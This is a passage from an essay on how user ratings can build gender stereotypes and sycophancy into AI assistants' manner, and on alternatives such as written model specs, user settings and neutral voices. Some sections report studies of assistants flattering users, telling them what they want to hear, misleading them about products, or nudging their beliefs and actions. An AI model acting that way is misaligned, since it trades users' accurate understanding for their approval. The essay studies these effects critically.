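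The test applies better to the default voices of the 2010s than to Ana, because people who told researchers they liked a female assistant had seldom been offered anything else. But an adaptive preference can be harmless, and someone who learns how it formed may decide to keep it.

### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin argued that whoever adds up people's preferences to make a collective decision is justified in excluding some of those preferences. We count preferences because we respect the people who hold them, so counting a preference for treating others as inferior would defeat the purpose. People also tend to drop wishes of their own that they couldn't justify to everyone else when they have to defend a proposal in public.

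Goodin's test therefore applies to the company that trains an assistant on ratings from Ana and millions of others. Ana may enjoy a male voice in private but be unwilling to argue that everyone's financial assistant should sound male because men are better with money. The company could then respect her choice in her own settings and leave it out of the training data. The appeals court in the Pan Am case did something similar when it accepted that passengers preferred stewardesses but refused to give that preference any weight. A drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and some, such as a preference for gentle corrections, don't insult anyone.

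These tests can give three different results for Ana's trust. She could be happy with it (endorsed, by Frankfurt's test), have acquired it in a world where bankers were men (suspect, by Elster's) and have no right to impose it on others (excluded, by Goodin's). Frankfurt's test is the closest to endorsement on reflection, provided that Ana knows what influenced her before she answers.

Ana's case is also easier than most, because trust includes a belief. She expects the male-sounding assistant to be right more often, but both assistants run on the same model, so she is mistaken. Telling her this might be enough to change her preference. Information wouldn't change the preference of someone who only likes the sound of a low voice, because that preference doesn't depend on a factual mistake.

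### Johan and Johanna

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 study by researchers at the University of Limerick, SKEMA Business School and the University of Zurich (IBTimes UK, *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less*, 2026). They had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with AI assistants that looked different but all used OpenAI's GPT-4 (Monitor, *Ljudje bi za »moško« umetno inteligenco plačali več kot za »žensko«*). The assistants included a traditional chatbot, a desktop robot with no face or movement, and a human-like avatar that sat next to the participant (Landymore, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, 2026).

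The assistant's avatar was a man called Johan for 93 participants and a woman called Johanna for the other 96. Participants had 4 Swiss francs of real money to share with their assistant, and those with Johanna gave 42 centimes less on average than those with Johan, according to *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* (Loupia, 2026). Both women and men gave Johanna less. *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the paper as finding no significant differences in trust or credit (how much of the work participants attributed to the assistant).

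Several news reports said that Johanna received 10.25 percent less than Johan. If Loupia's figures are right, that percentage must refer to the whole 4 francs, not to Johan's pay. For 42 centimes to be 10.25 percent of Johan's pay, he would have had to receive about 4.10 francs, more than the total. The relative gap would then be larger than reported. If Johan received 2 francs, for instance, Johanna received 21 percent less.

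In interviews, participants expressed principles of fairness and said they had no preference for an AI with male or female attributes. They also denied that human-like assistants swayed them, according to Landymore, although they gave the avatars more money and credit than the other assistants. Participants in the 1997 Stanford experiment similarly insisted that a computer's voice had made no difference to their ratings. The contrast between what people say and what they do is sharper when money is involved, because a participant who gives an assistant less can keep the difference.

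The study doesn't show whether people would disown the pay gap if they saw it. No participant worked with both avatars, so nobody knowingly paid a woman less than a man for the same work. A person who gave Johanna 1.50 francs doesn't know what they would have given Johan. The gap is only a difference between the averages of two groups, so the interviewers couldn't have shown it to anyone until they had the data from both.

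The gap may not be entirely about gender either. Participants found Johanna less human-like than Johan, and both avatars received more money than the desk robot, so Johanna may have received less because she seemed less human. People may also see a male figure as the more typical human, in which case the two explanations overlap. With only one avatar of each gender, the study can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of Johanna's other features. It also used a single set of office tasks, so it doesn't show whether Johanna would have earned more in a caring job.

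Other experiments with money had different results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma run by Bazazi and colleagues, participants cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male. But the participants had a reason to think about what their partner would do, whereas an assistant that has finished its work can't do anything in return.

The trust result matters most for someone like Ana, and it is inconclusive. With 93 and 96 people, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. *The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design* studied financial assistants in Hong Kong, using male and female avatars at four levels of human-likeness. Its 14 participants were mostly neutral about the avatar's gender, but the sample is small, and people may be as unaware of their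 leanings about financial advisers as they are about office assistants.

### Which preference is the truer one?

Interviewing people in person encourages socially acceptable answers. Few people would tell an interviewer that they think a female assistant deserves less money, even if they do think so. People may therefore have stated the fairness principles only to be polite, while the payments show what they really want.

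The payments are not especially reliable evidence of what users would endorse on reflection either. Participants divided a small sum with a machine that can't spend it, probably without much thought, and reflection is supposed to improve on such quick decisions. People also often break sincere resolutions, as when someone who wants to be fit skips the gym.

Monitor places the interviews before the tasks, which would make the answers predictions about how people would treat male and female assistants, and these could be honest but wrong. If the interviews came afterwards, participants may have been defending what they had just done. Either way, the answers don't show endorsement on reflection, because participants had not yet learned about the gap.

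Researchers could use a list experiment to estimate how many people deny these preferences only out of politeness. One group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many of them it agrees with. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would rather take financial advice from a male-sounding assistant." If the groups agree with an average of 2.0 and 2.3 statements, about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has had to admit it. If almost everyone denies the preference in interviews, then most people who hold it are denying it there, probably out of politeness.

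### When raters learn about their bias

Students' ratings of their teachers are a better test, because they resemble users' ratings of assistants and because researchers have tried telling the students about their bias. *Reducing Discrimination in the Field* (Boring and Philippe, 2021) describes an experiment at a French university where students had been rating female teachers lower than male ones. Before the next evaluations, some students received an email asking them not to discriminate. Others received the same appeal with evidence that earlier students, especially men, had been biased against women.

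The appeal alone had no significant effect. Adding the evidence reduced the bias, mainly because male students gave female teachers higher ratings. These students could have ignored the email if they considered the lower ratings fair, so their response suggests that some of them did not endorse the bias once they knew about it. Holding the right principles also seems not to be enough, since reminding students of the principle changed little unless they also learned that students like them were breaking it.

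Professional referees reacted even more strongly. In 2007 the American press widely reported a study that found racial bias in the fouls called by basketball referees. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2018) found that the bias continued until the coverage and then disappeared. But referees are supposed to be impartial and knew that the public was watching. A user who rates an assistant at home has no such duty and no audience, so learning about a bias might change their ratings less.

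Thinking longer does not always bring people closer to what they want. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993) describes an experiment in which people chose a poster to take home. Those who first had to think about the reasons for their preferences tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. They may have given weight to reasons that were easy to put into words and neglected what they enjoyed. Similarly, a user who has to justify liking a soothing voice might reject it because the reasons sound silly, and later miss it.

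This is a reason to give people facts about what influenced them without making them write an essay about it, and to ask them again later.

### Flattery that people see through

Knowledge seems to protect people less against flattery. B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested this in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they had been told was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback did. They reacted much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

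An influence can still affect people who know about it, even if they don't endorse it, just as people still see an optical illusion after learning how it works. Fogg and Nass did not ask participants whether they wanted to be flattered, and their sample of 41 people was small.

Some users say they want sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy: How Users Flag and Respond* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana analyzed Reddit discussions and found that users had their own ways of catching sycophancy, such as comparing several assistants or checking whether one contradicted itself. Many tried to suppress it with carefully worded prompts. But some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation knew about the behaviour and valued it as emotional support. By Frankfurt's test, they endorse it, or come close to doing so. The sample consists of people who chose to write about the subject, so it cannot show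 how common either attitude is.

People can also recognize flattery in general but miss it when they are being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased. The people who talked to Cheng and colleagues' supportive chatbot also called it objective. Someone who asks for comfort after a quarrel may endorse the kind words without realizing that the conversation is also making them more certain they were right. To endorse that effect too, they would need to know its size, just as Naveed and Fain's participants would have needed to see the personas' test scores.

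### Ratings before and after the consequences

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing immediate approval with later judgement. The researchers looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by scripting a message to the user's partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user had acted on such advice or adopted the assistant's value judgements, and some users expressed regret.

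Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs were an exception and continued to rate their conversations favourably. We would expect this if people regret a conversation only when they find out that it misled or harmed them. Users can see when a message has ended a friendship, but a false belief can feel exactly like a true one. Stereotypes are probably like false beliefs in this respect, because nothing would show Ana that she had trusted a voice. The comparison is also between different conversations, so it does not show whether any one person changed their mind.

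*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how delaying ratings affects training, using simulated customers who asked a chatbot for advice. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to describe products too favourably, which raised satisfaction but left customers worse off. Ratings that took later outcomes into account were a better guide to what had helped. However, customers can learn from later outcomes that a purchase was disappointing, but not that the chatbot's gentle manner was a mistake.

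### How to measure endorsement

Researchers could run one experiment in which they ask people to rate an assistant, tell them what influenced the rating, let them change it, and follow up with them weeks later. None of these studies included all four steps.

Each participant would ask an assistant real financial questions, and its voice would change at random between male and female. The same model would produce the answers for both voices. Participants would rate each answer in private. The difference between their average ratings for the two voices would measure how much the voice affected their ratings.

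The researchers would then have to describe this influence truthfully, which is difficult when each person rates only a few answers. Suppose Ana rates 20 answers in each voice, the male voice scores half a point higher on average, and her ratings normally vary by about a point. The margin of error on that gap would be about 0.6 points in either direction, so the gap could be due to chance. She would need to rate more than 60 answers in each voice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true half-point gap. It would be more honest to show most people the group average, with their own gap and its margin of error beside it.

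One group would receive this information and learn that both voices gave equally good advice. People may change their ratings simply because they are invited to, so a comparison group would read something unrelated, such as how speech software works. A third group would learn that a harmless feature, such as the speed of the voice, had affected its ratings. If people withdrew their preference for a faster voice as readily as their preference for a male one, they would be reacting to the news that they had been influenced, not to the stereotype.

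Everyone could then revise their ratings, again in private, and choose the voice they would keep for the next six weeks. A choice with consequences gives people less reason to put on a show of fairness. At the end of the six weeks, they would rate new answers in both voices. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Extra points for the male voice | At first | After the information | Six weeks later |
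|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the voice's influence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Told something unrelated | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The share of the preference that remains is the informed group's gap divided by the comparison group's. Here it is 25 percent at first (0.1 / 0.4) and 75 percent after six weeks (0.3 / 0.4). A company that asked users only at the start would conclude that they had rejected the stereotype, although most of its effect on their ratings had returned six weeks later.

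The return could mean that people had decided on reflection that they liked the male voice after all, or that they had slipped back into a habit. To find out which, the researchers would ask participants at both points whether they wanted their ratings used as given or adjusted to remove the voice's average effect. Someone whose ratings still favour the male voice but who asks for the adjustment is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

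The experiment would have to be large. If people's personal gaps vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of 0.3 between the two groups takes about 175 people in each. Detecting the difference of 0.1 that remains after six weeks takes nearly 1,600 in each, plus extra at the start to allow for dropouts. A company that already tests new versions on its users could find that many people much more easily than a laboratory could.

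A version of the experiment that tests deference would keep the assistant's voice constant and vary how often it sided with the user. Participants would learn how much more certain the agreeable assistant had made people like them, and could then keep it or switch. Some would probably want to keep the warmth without the agreement, so the researchers should offer the two separately.

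## Alternatives to letting approval set the character

Instead of letting ratings decide what an assistant is like, companies can write down the character they want, let each user choose one, or design an assistant that gives few signs of belonging to a social group. All three give the average rater less influence, but the people who write the description, choose a character or decide what counts as neutral can still reintroduce stereotypes.

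### A written description

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company reorganized it in October 2026 around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. This is close to endorsement on reflection, but the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

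OpenAI's Model Spec protects some traits more than others. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are defaults that can shift with hints in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. This stricter rule partly covers flattery, since the model should be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy. It also partly covers confidence, since honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. Gentleness and firmness count as tone, so they can drift from topic to topic without breaking any rule.

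The Spec offers less protection against stereotypes in the assistant's own manner. The February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had a rule about upholding fairness. But a model can treat every user fairly and still sound soothing in the role of a nurse and commanding in the role of a lawyer. The October 2026 revision may have made this more likely, because it removed most of the detailed guidance on style and added a default of following relevant social norms. Norms for how a nurse should talk may include stereotypes about women.

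Mowshowitz contrasts the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Users may rely on Claude under this version if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. A description of character can guide a model in situations that no rule covers, but it leaves more to the model's idea of a caring or wise person, which may include a gender or an age.

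These documents influence a model only if developers build them into training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then uses the principles to choose between pairs of new answers, and its choices replace some or all of the human choices used to train a reward model. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant written rules before it answers.

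There is some evidence that models follow such texts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each designed around one clause of OpenAI's Model Spec. An AI grader scored every answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The older models scored lower partly because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest scorer, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

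A written specification can also describe behavior that the models don't yet show. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October revision and said it was exploring new training methods. On the day it published the revision, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language" for people who use ChatGPT free or on its Go plan (Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026)). It did not change the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. That model may already have flattered people less, but the episode shows that the amount of flattery can vary under the same Spec.

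The main objection to written descriptions is that they replace the raters' stereotypes with those of the developers and the base model. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and the company also collects public feedback. This group is wider than a small design team, but most of its members work for one company and may find the same manner natural. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that they have little outside advice to draw on.

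The base model fills in whatever the writers leave out. OpenAI acknowledges that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn to give the right answers for unintended reasons. Clear examples would help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An AI judge can misapply even an explicit rule. Gaebler and colleagues found that a judge with principles against sycophancy still rewarded it.

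A written description still has an advantage over ratings, because critics can point to a sentence and argue about it, which they can't do with a preference spread over millions of clicks.

### Letting users choose

One aim in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to let users customize the assistant as much as is safe and feasible. Besides the warmth and enthusiasm settings mentioned earlier, ChatGPT's named styles in late 2025 included Professional, Friendly, Candid and Efficient. Siri's English voices include one meant to sound gender-ambiguous. In 2019, by contrast, about 70 percent of voice assistants offered only a female voice, according to a study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite.

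Companies have published little about which options people choose, and a bare count would be hard to interpret because many users never change a setting. Suppose that 10 percent of users open the voice menu, and that 60 percent of those want a male voice and 40 percent a female one. The share who end up with a female voice then depends almost entirely on the default:

| How the assistant starts | Users who end up with a female voice |
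|---|---|
| Female voice by default | 94% |
| Male voice by default | 4% |
| Everyone must choose, with the same tastes as those who open the menu | 40% |

A company that started every customer with a female voice could report that 94 percent kept it, even if most of those who cared enough to change voices preferred a male one. Assigning starting voices at random, as Google began doing in 2019, avoids this problem. In this example, 6 percent of people who started with a female voice would switch, compared with 4 percent of those who started with a male voice. These rates would show that people who care enough to switch prefer a male voice by 60 to 40.

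Offering a fair set of options doesn't stop people from choosing by stereotype. Google labelled its voices by colour, but anyone who plays the samples can still pick the one that sounds like their idea of a banker. As with Ana's financial assistant, a company can respect that choice without training the next model on it.

A menu of preset styles can also contain a stereotype. If a company's Professional style had a low voice and rarely expressed doubt, while its Friendly style had a high voice and agreed readily, a user who wanted a friendly assistant would have to accept a deferential one. Separate settings for voice, warmth and directness would avoid this. None of these settings should make the assistant agree with false claims.

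Personalization makes it harder to tell whether a user chose a persona or merely approved of it. The current Spec discusses how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. An assistant might notice that a user responds better to a firm tone about money and a gentle one about children, then adopt both without asking. That would again be optimizing for approval, but separately for each user. The Spec warns against treating a prediction as a decision, which suggests that the assistant should instead describe the pattern and ask whether the user wants it.

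### Removing or mixing the cue

Designers can also try to remove the cue that triggers the stereotype. In a voice, the main cue is pitch. Men's speaking voices average about 100 to 120 hertz and women's about 200 to 220, and the range from roughly 145 to 165 is ambiguous. Designers also have to adjust the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which are lower in men because their vocal tracts are longer on average. Mooshammer and Etzrodt adjusted pitch and formants to make male, female and ambiguous versions of a single synthetic voice, so the three did not differ in accent or speaking style.

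Most people still heard a gender. Längle, Schlögl and colleagues (2024), in *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants*, got a similar result with a voice that recommended software or a pen to German speakers. Mooshammer and Etzrodt also report figures for Q, a voice that its designers intended to be genderless, and for the robot Pepper, to which Bryant and colleagues gave an ambiguous voice:

| Voice | Number of ratings | Neither | Male | Female |
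|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,500 | 50% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Mooshammer and Etzrodt | 113 | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Längle and colleagues | 161 | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Pepper | 50 | 30% | 64% | 6% |

The researchers asked the question in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But in three of the four tests, more people heard a man than a woman. A company that replaced a female default with a "neutral" voice might therefore give many users a voice they hear as male.

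These voices could still weaken role-fit effects, which seem to depend on a strong impression of gender. Over half of Mooshammer and Etzrodt's listeners called the ambiguous voice "rather" male or "rather" female. Only about a quarter placed it at either end of the scale, compared with about 90 percent for the ordinary male and female voices.

However, people may still hear a gender in an ambiguous voice because of what it talks about. When the ambiguous voice talked about airplanes, penguins or love, the topic alone made no significant difference to how people heard it. But people who considered their topic feminine rated the voice about two points more feminine, on a five-point scale, than people who considered theirs masculine. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who hears a woman talking about love may then rate love as a more feminine subject. If the topic does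 affect how people hear the voice, an ambiguous assistant might sound like a woman when it discusses babies and like a man when it discusses shares.

The known drawbacks are small, but researchers have measured few of the possible ones. Listeners rated the ambiguous voice slightly lower than the female one for traits such as competence and assertiveness (2.97 versus 3.25 out of 5). Its rating for warmth and similar traits fell between those of the male and female voices. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, showed 359 people masculine, feminine and neutral computer-generated faces. The face's gender alone had no significant effect on perceived agency or communion, so the neutral faces did not clearly reduce stereotypes. Non-binary participants rated all three kinds of face lower than men and women did. Reina and colleagues recommend offering a variety of customizable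 characters instead of searching for a neutral one. None of these results shows how much people would trust an ambiguous voice after months of use.

Removing gender also leaves other social cues in place. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite research on two of Siri's newer voices, in which about as many listeners thought the speaker was Black as thought the speaker was white. In some languages, even plain text contains strong cues. Japanese has many words for "I", which can suggest a speaker's gender, age, region and formality. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) showed 201 people in Japan silent videos of ChatGPT using ten sets of pronouns to answer questions about subjects such as Mount Fuji and sushi. Changing the pronouns alone changed what kind of person ChatGPT seemed to be. There is a gender-neutral option, but it can seem evasive.

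Instead of searching for a neutral voice, a company can mix cues by assigning voices at random. Some people then hear a woman explain pensions and others hear a man explain nappies, so the assistant no longer pairs each gender with its traditional subject. Users who dislike the mismatch can switch voices, but if enough of them do, the old pattern will return.

For a text assistant, the equivalent of a neutral voice is a manner that stays the same across topics. This could reduce approval only slightly. In the earlier example of caring and technical requests, the best fixed manner would match the adaptable model's on half the requests and lose 55 to 45 on the other half, so it would win 47.5 percent of comparisons overall. But developers would still have to choose the fixed manner, and if they think of a brisk, confident style as simply professional, they may make a stereotypically masculine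 manner the standard for every topic. Uniformity would also be unkind, because a parent whose child is seriously ill needs a gentler answer than someone comparing prams. The manner should depend on the user's situation rather than on the gender people associate with the topic.

### Example: more doubt about childcare than finance

Suppose that an assistant answers 1,000 questions about childcare and 1,000 about personal finance, and gets 80 percent right in both. It hedges (expresses doubt) more often about childcare. The numbers are invented:

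| | Childcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that it hedges | 320 of 800 (40%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Wrong answers that it hedges | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All answers that it hedges | 46% | 26% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 11% | 14% |
| Hedged answers that are correct | 70% | 62% |

In both finance and childcare, the assistant hedges wrong answers more often than correct ones, so its hedging is informative. But a confident answer is more likely to be wrong about finance than about childcare, and parents receive more needless warnings than investors. The assistant sounds tentative about childcare, which people associate with women, and authoritative about finance, which they associate with men.

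This pattern alone does not prove that a stereotype causes the difference in hedging. Equal overall accuracy can hide differences between questions, since one subject may have many questions of medium difficulty and the other a mix of easy and impossible ones. Testers could ask each question 20 times and compare hedging only between questions that the assistant gets right equally often. They would also need to account for danger, because a mistake about a baby's medicine can be worse than one about a savings account. Electrical repairs would be a useful comparison because they are also dangerous, but people associate them with men. If the assistant hedged more about childcare than about wiring when accuracy and danger were equal, a stereotype would be a more likely cause.

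A written description of the character lets a developer call the gap in confidence a fault. OpenAI's Spec already covers honesty about uncertainty, and an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). But a test like Guo and Wolfe's would probably miss the problem, because it grades each conversation separately. A cautious answer about teething and a confident one about mortgages could both pass. To catch the gap, the developer would need matched questions from both subjects and a rule that answers equally likely to be wrong should express the same amount of doubt.

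Training could then reward answers that follow this rule. The AI judge would need the measured error rates, because otherwise it might treat extra doubt in answers about children as a professional norm. The assistant could still tell a parent when to call a doctor, because that advice is about danger and doesn't imply that the answer is uncertain. Correcting a reward model's general dislike of hedging, as Fein and colleagues did, would not be enough, because the assistant could hedge more in both subjects without closing the gap between them.

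User choice is a poor way to detect the problem. Someone who asks only about childcare can't tell that the assistant hedges less about money. A setting for more direct answers might halve the hedging in both subjects, to 23 percent for childcare and 13 percent for money, but the assistant would still hedge nearly twice as often about childcare. Choice becomes useful once the company discloses the difference. A parent who wants extra caution could then ask for more sources, a second check or a list of warning signs, none of which requires the assistant to pretend to be less sure than it is.

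The company could keep the assistant's manner constant by applying the same threshold to every subject, such as hedging whenever the estimated chance of error is above 25 percent. It could then measure any remaining gap before each release. With 1,000 questions per subject, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 4 points, but reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 1,400 questions per subject. A gender-ambiguous voice would not help, because the assistant would still hedge unevenly across subjects.

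Closing the gap would also show whether users had been rewarding it. Suppose the new version hedges 36 percent of its answers in both subjects, which keeps the total the same. If users dislike doubt equally in both subjects, an A/B test should show approval rising for childcare and falling by about as much for finance. If they like a tentative childcare adviser and a confident financial one, approval should fall for both. The company would then need a launch rule, like the ones OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode, that lets it release the less popular version.
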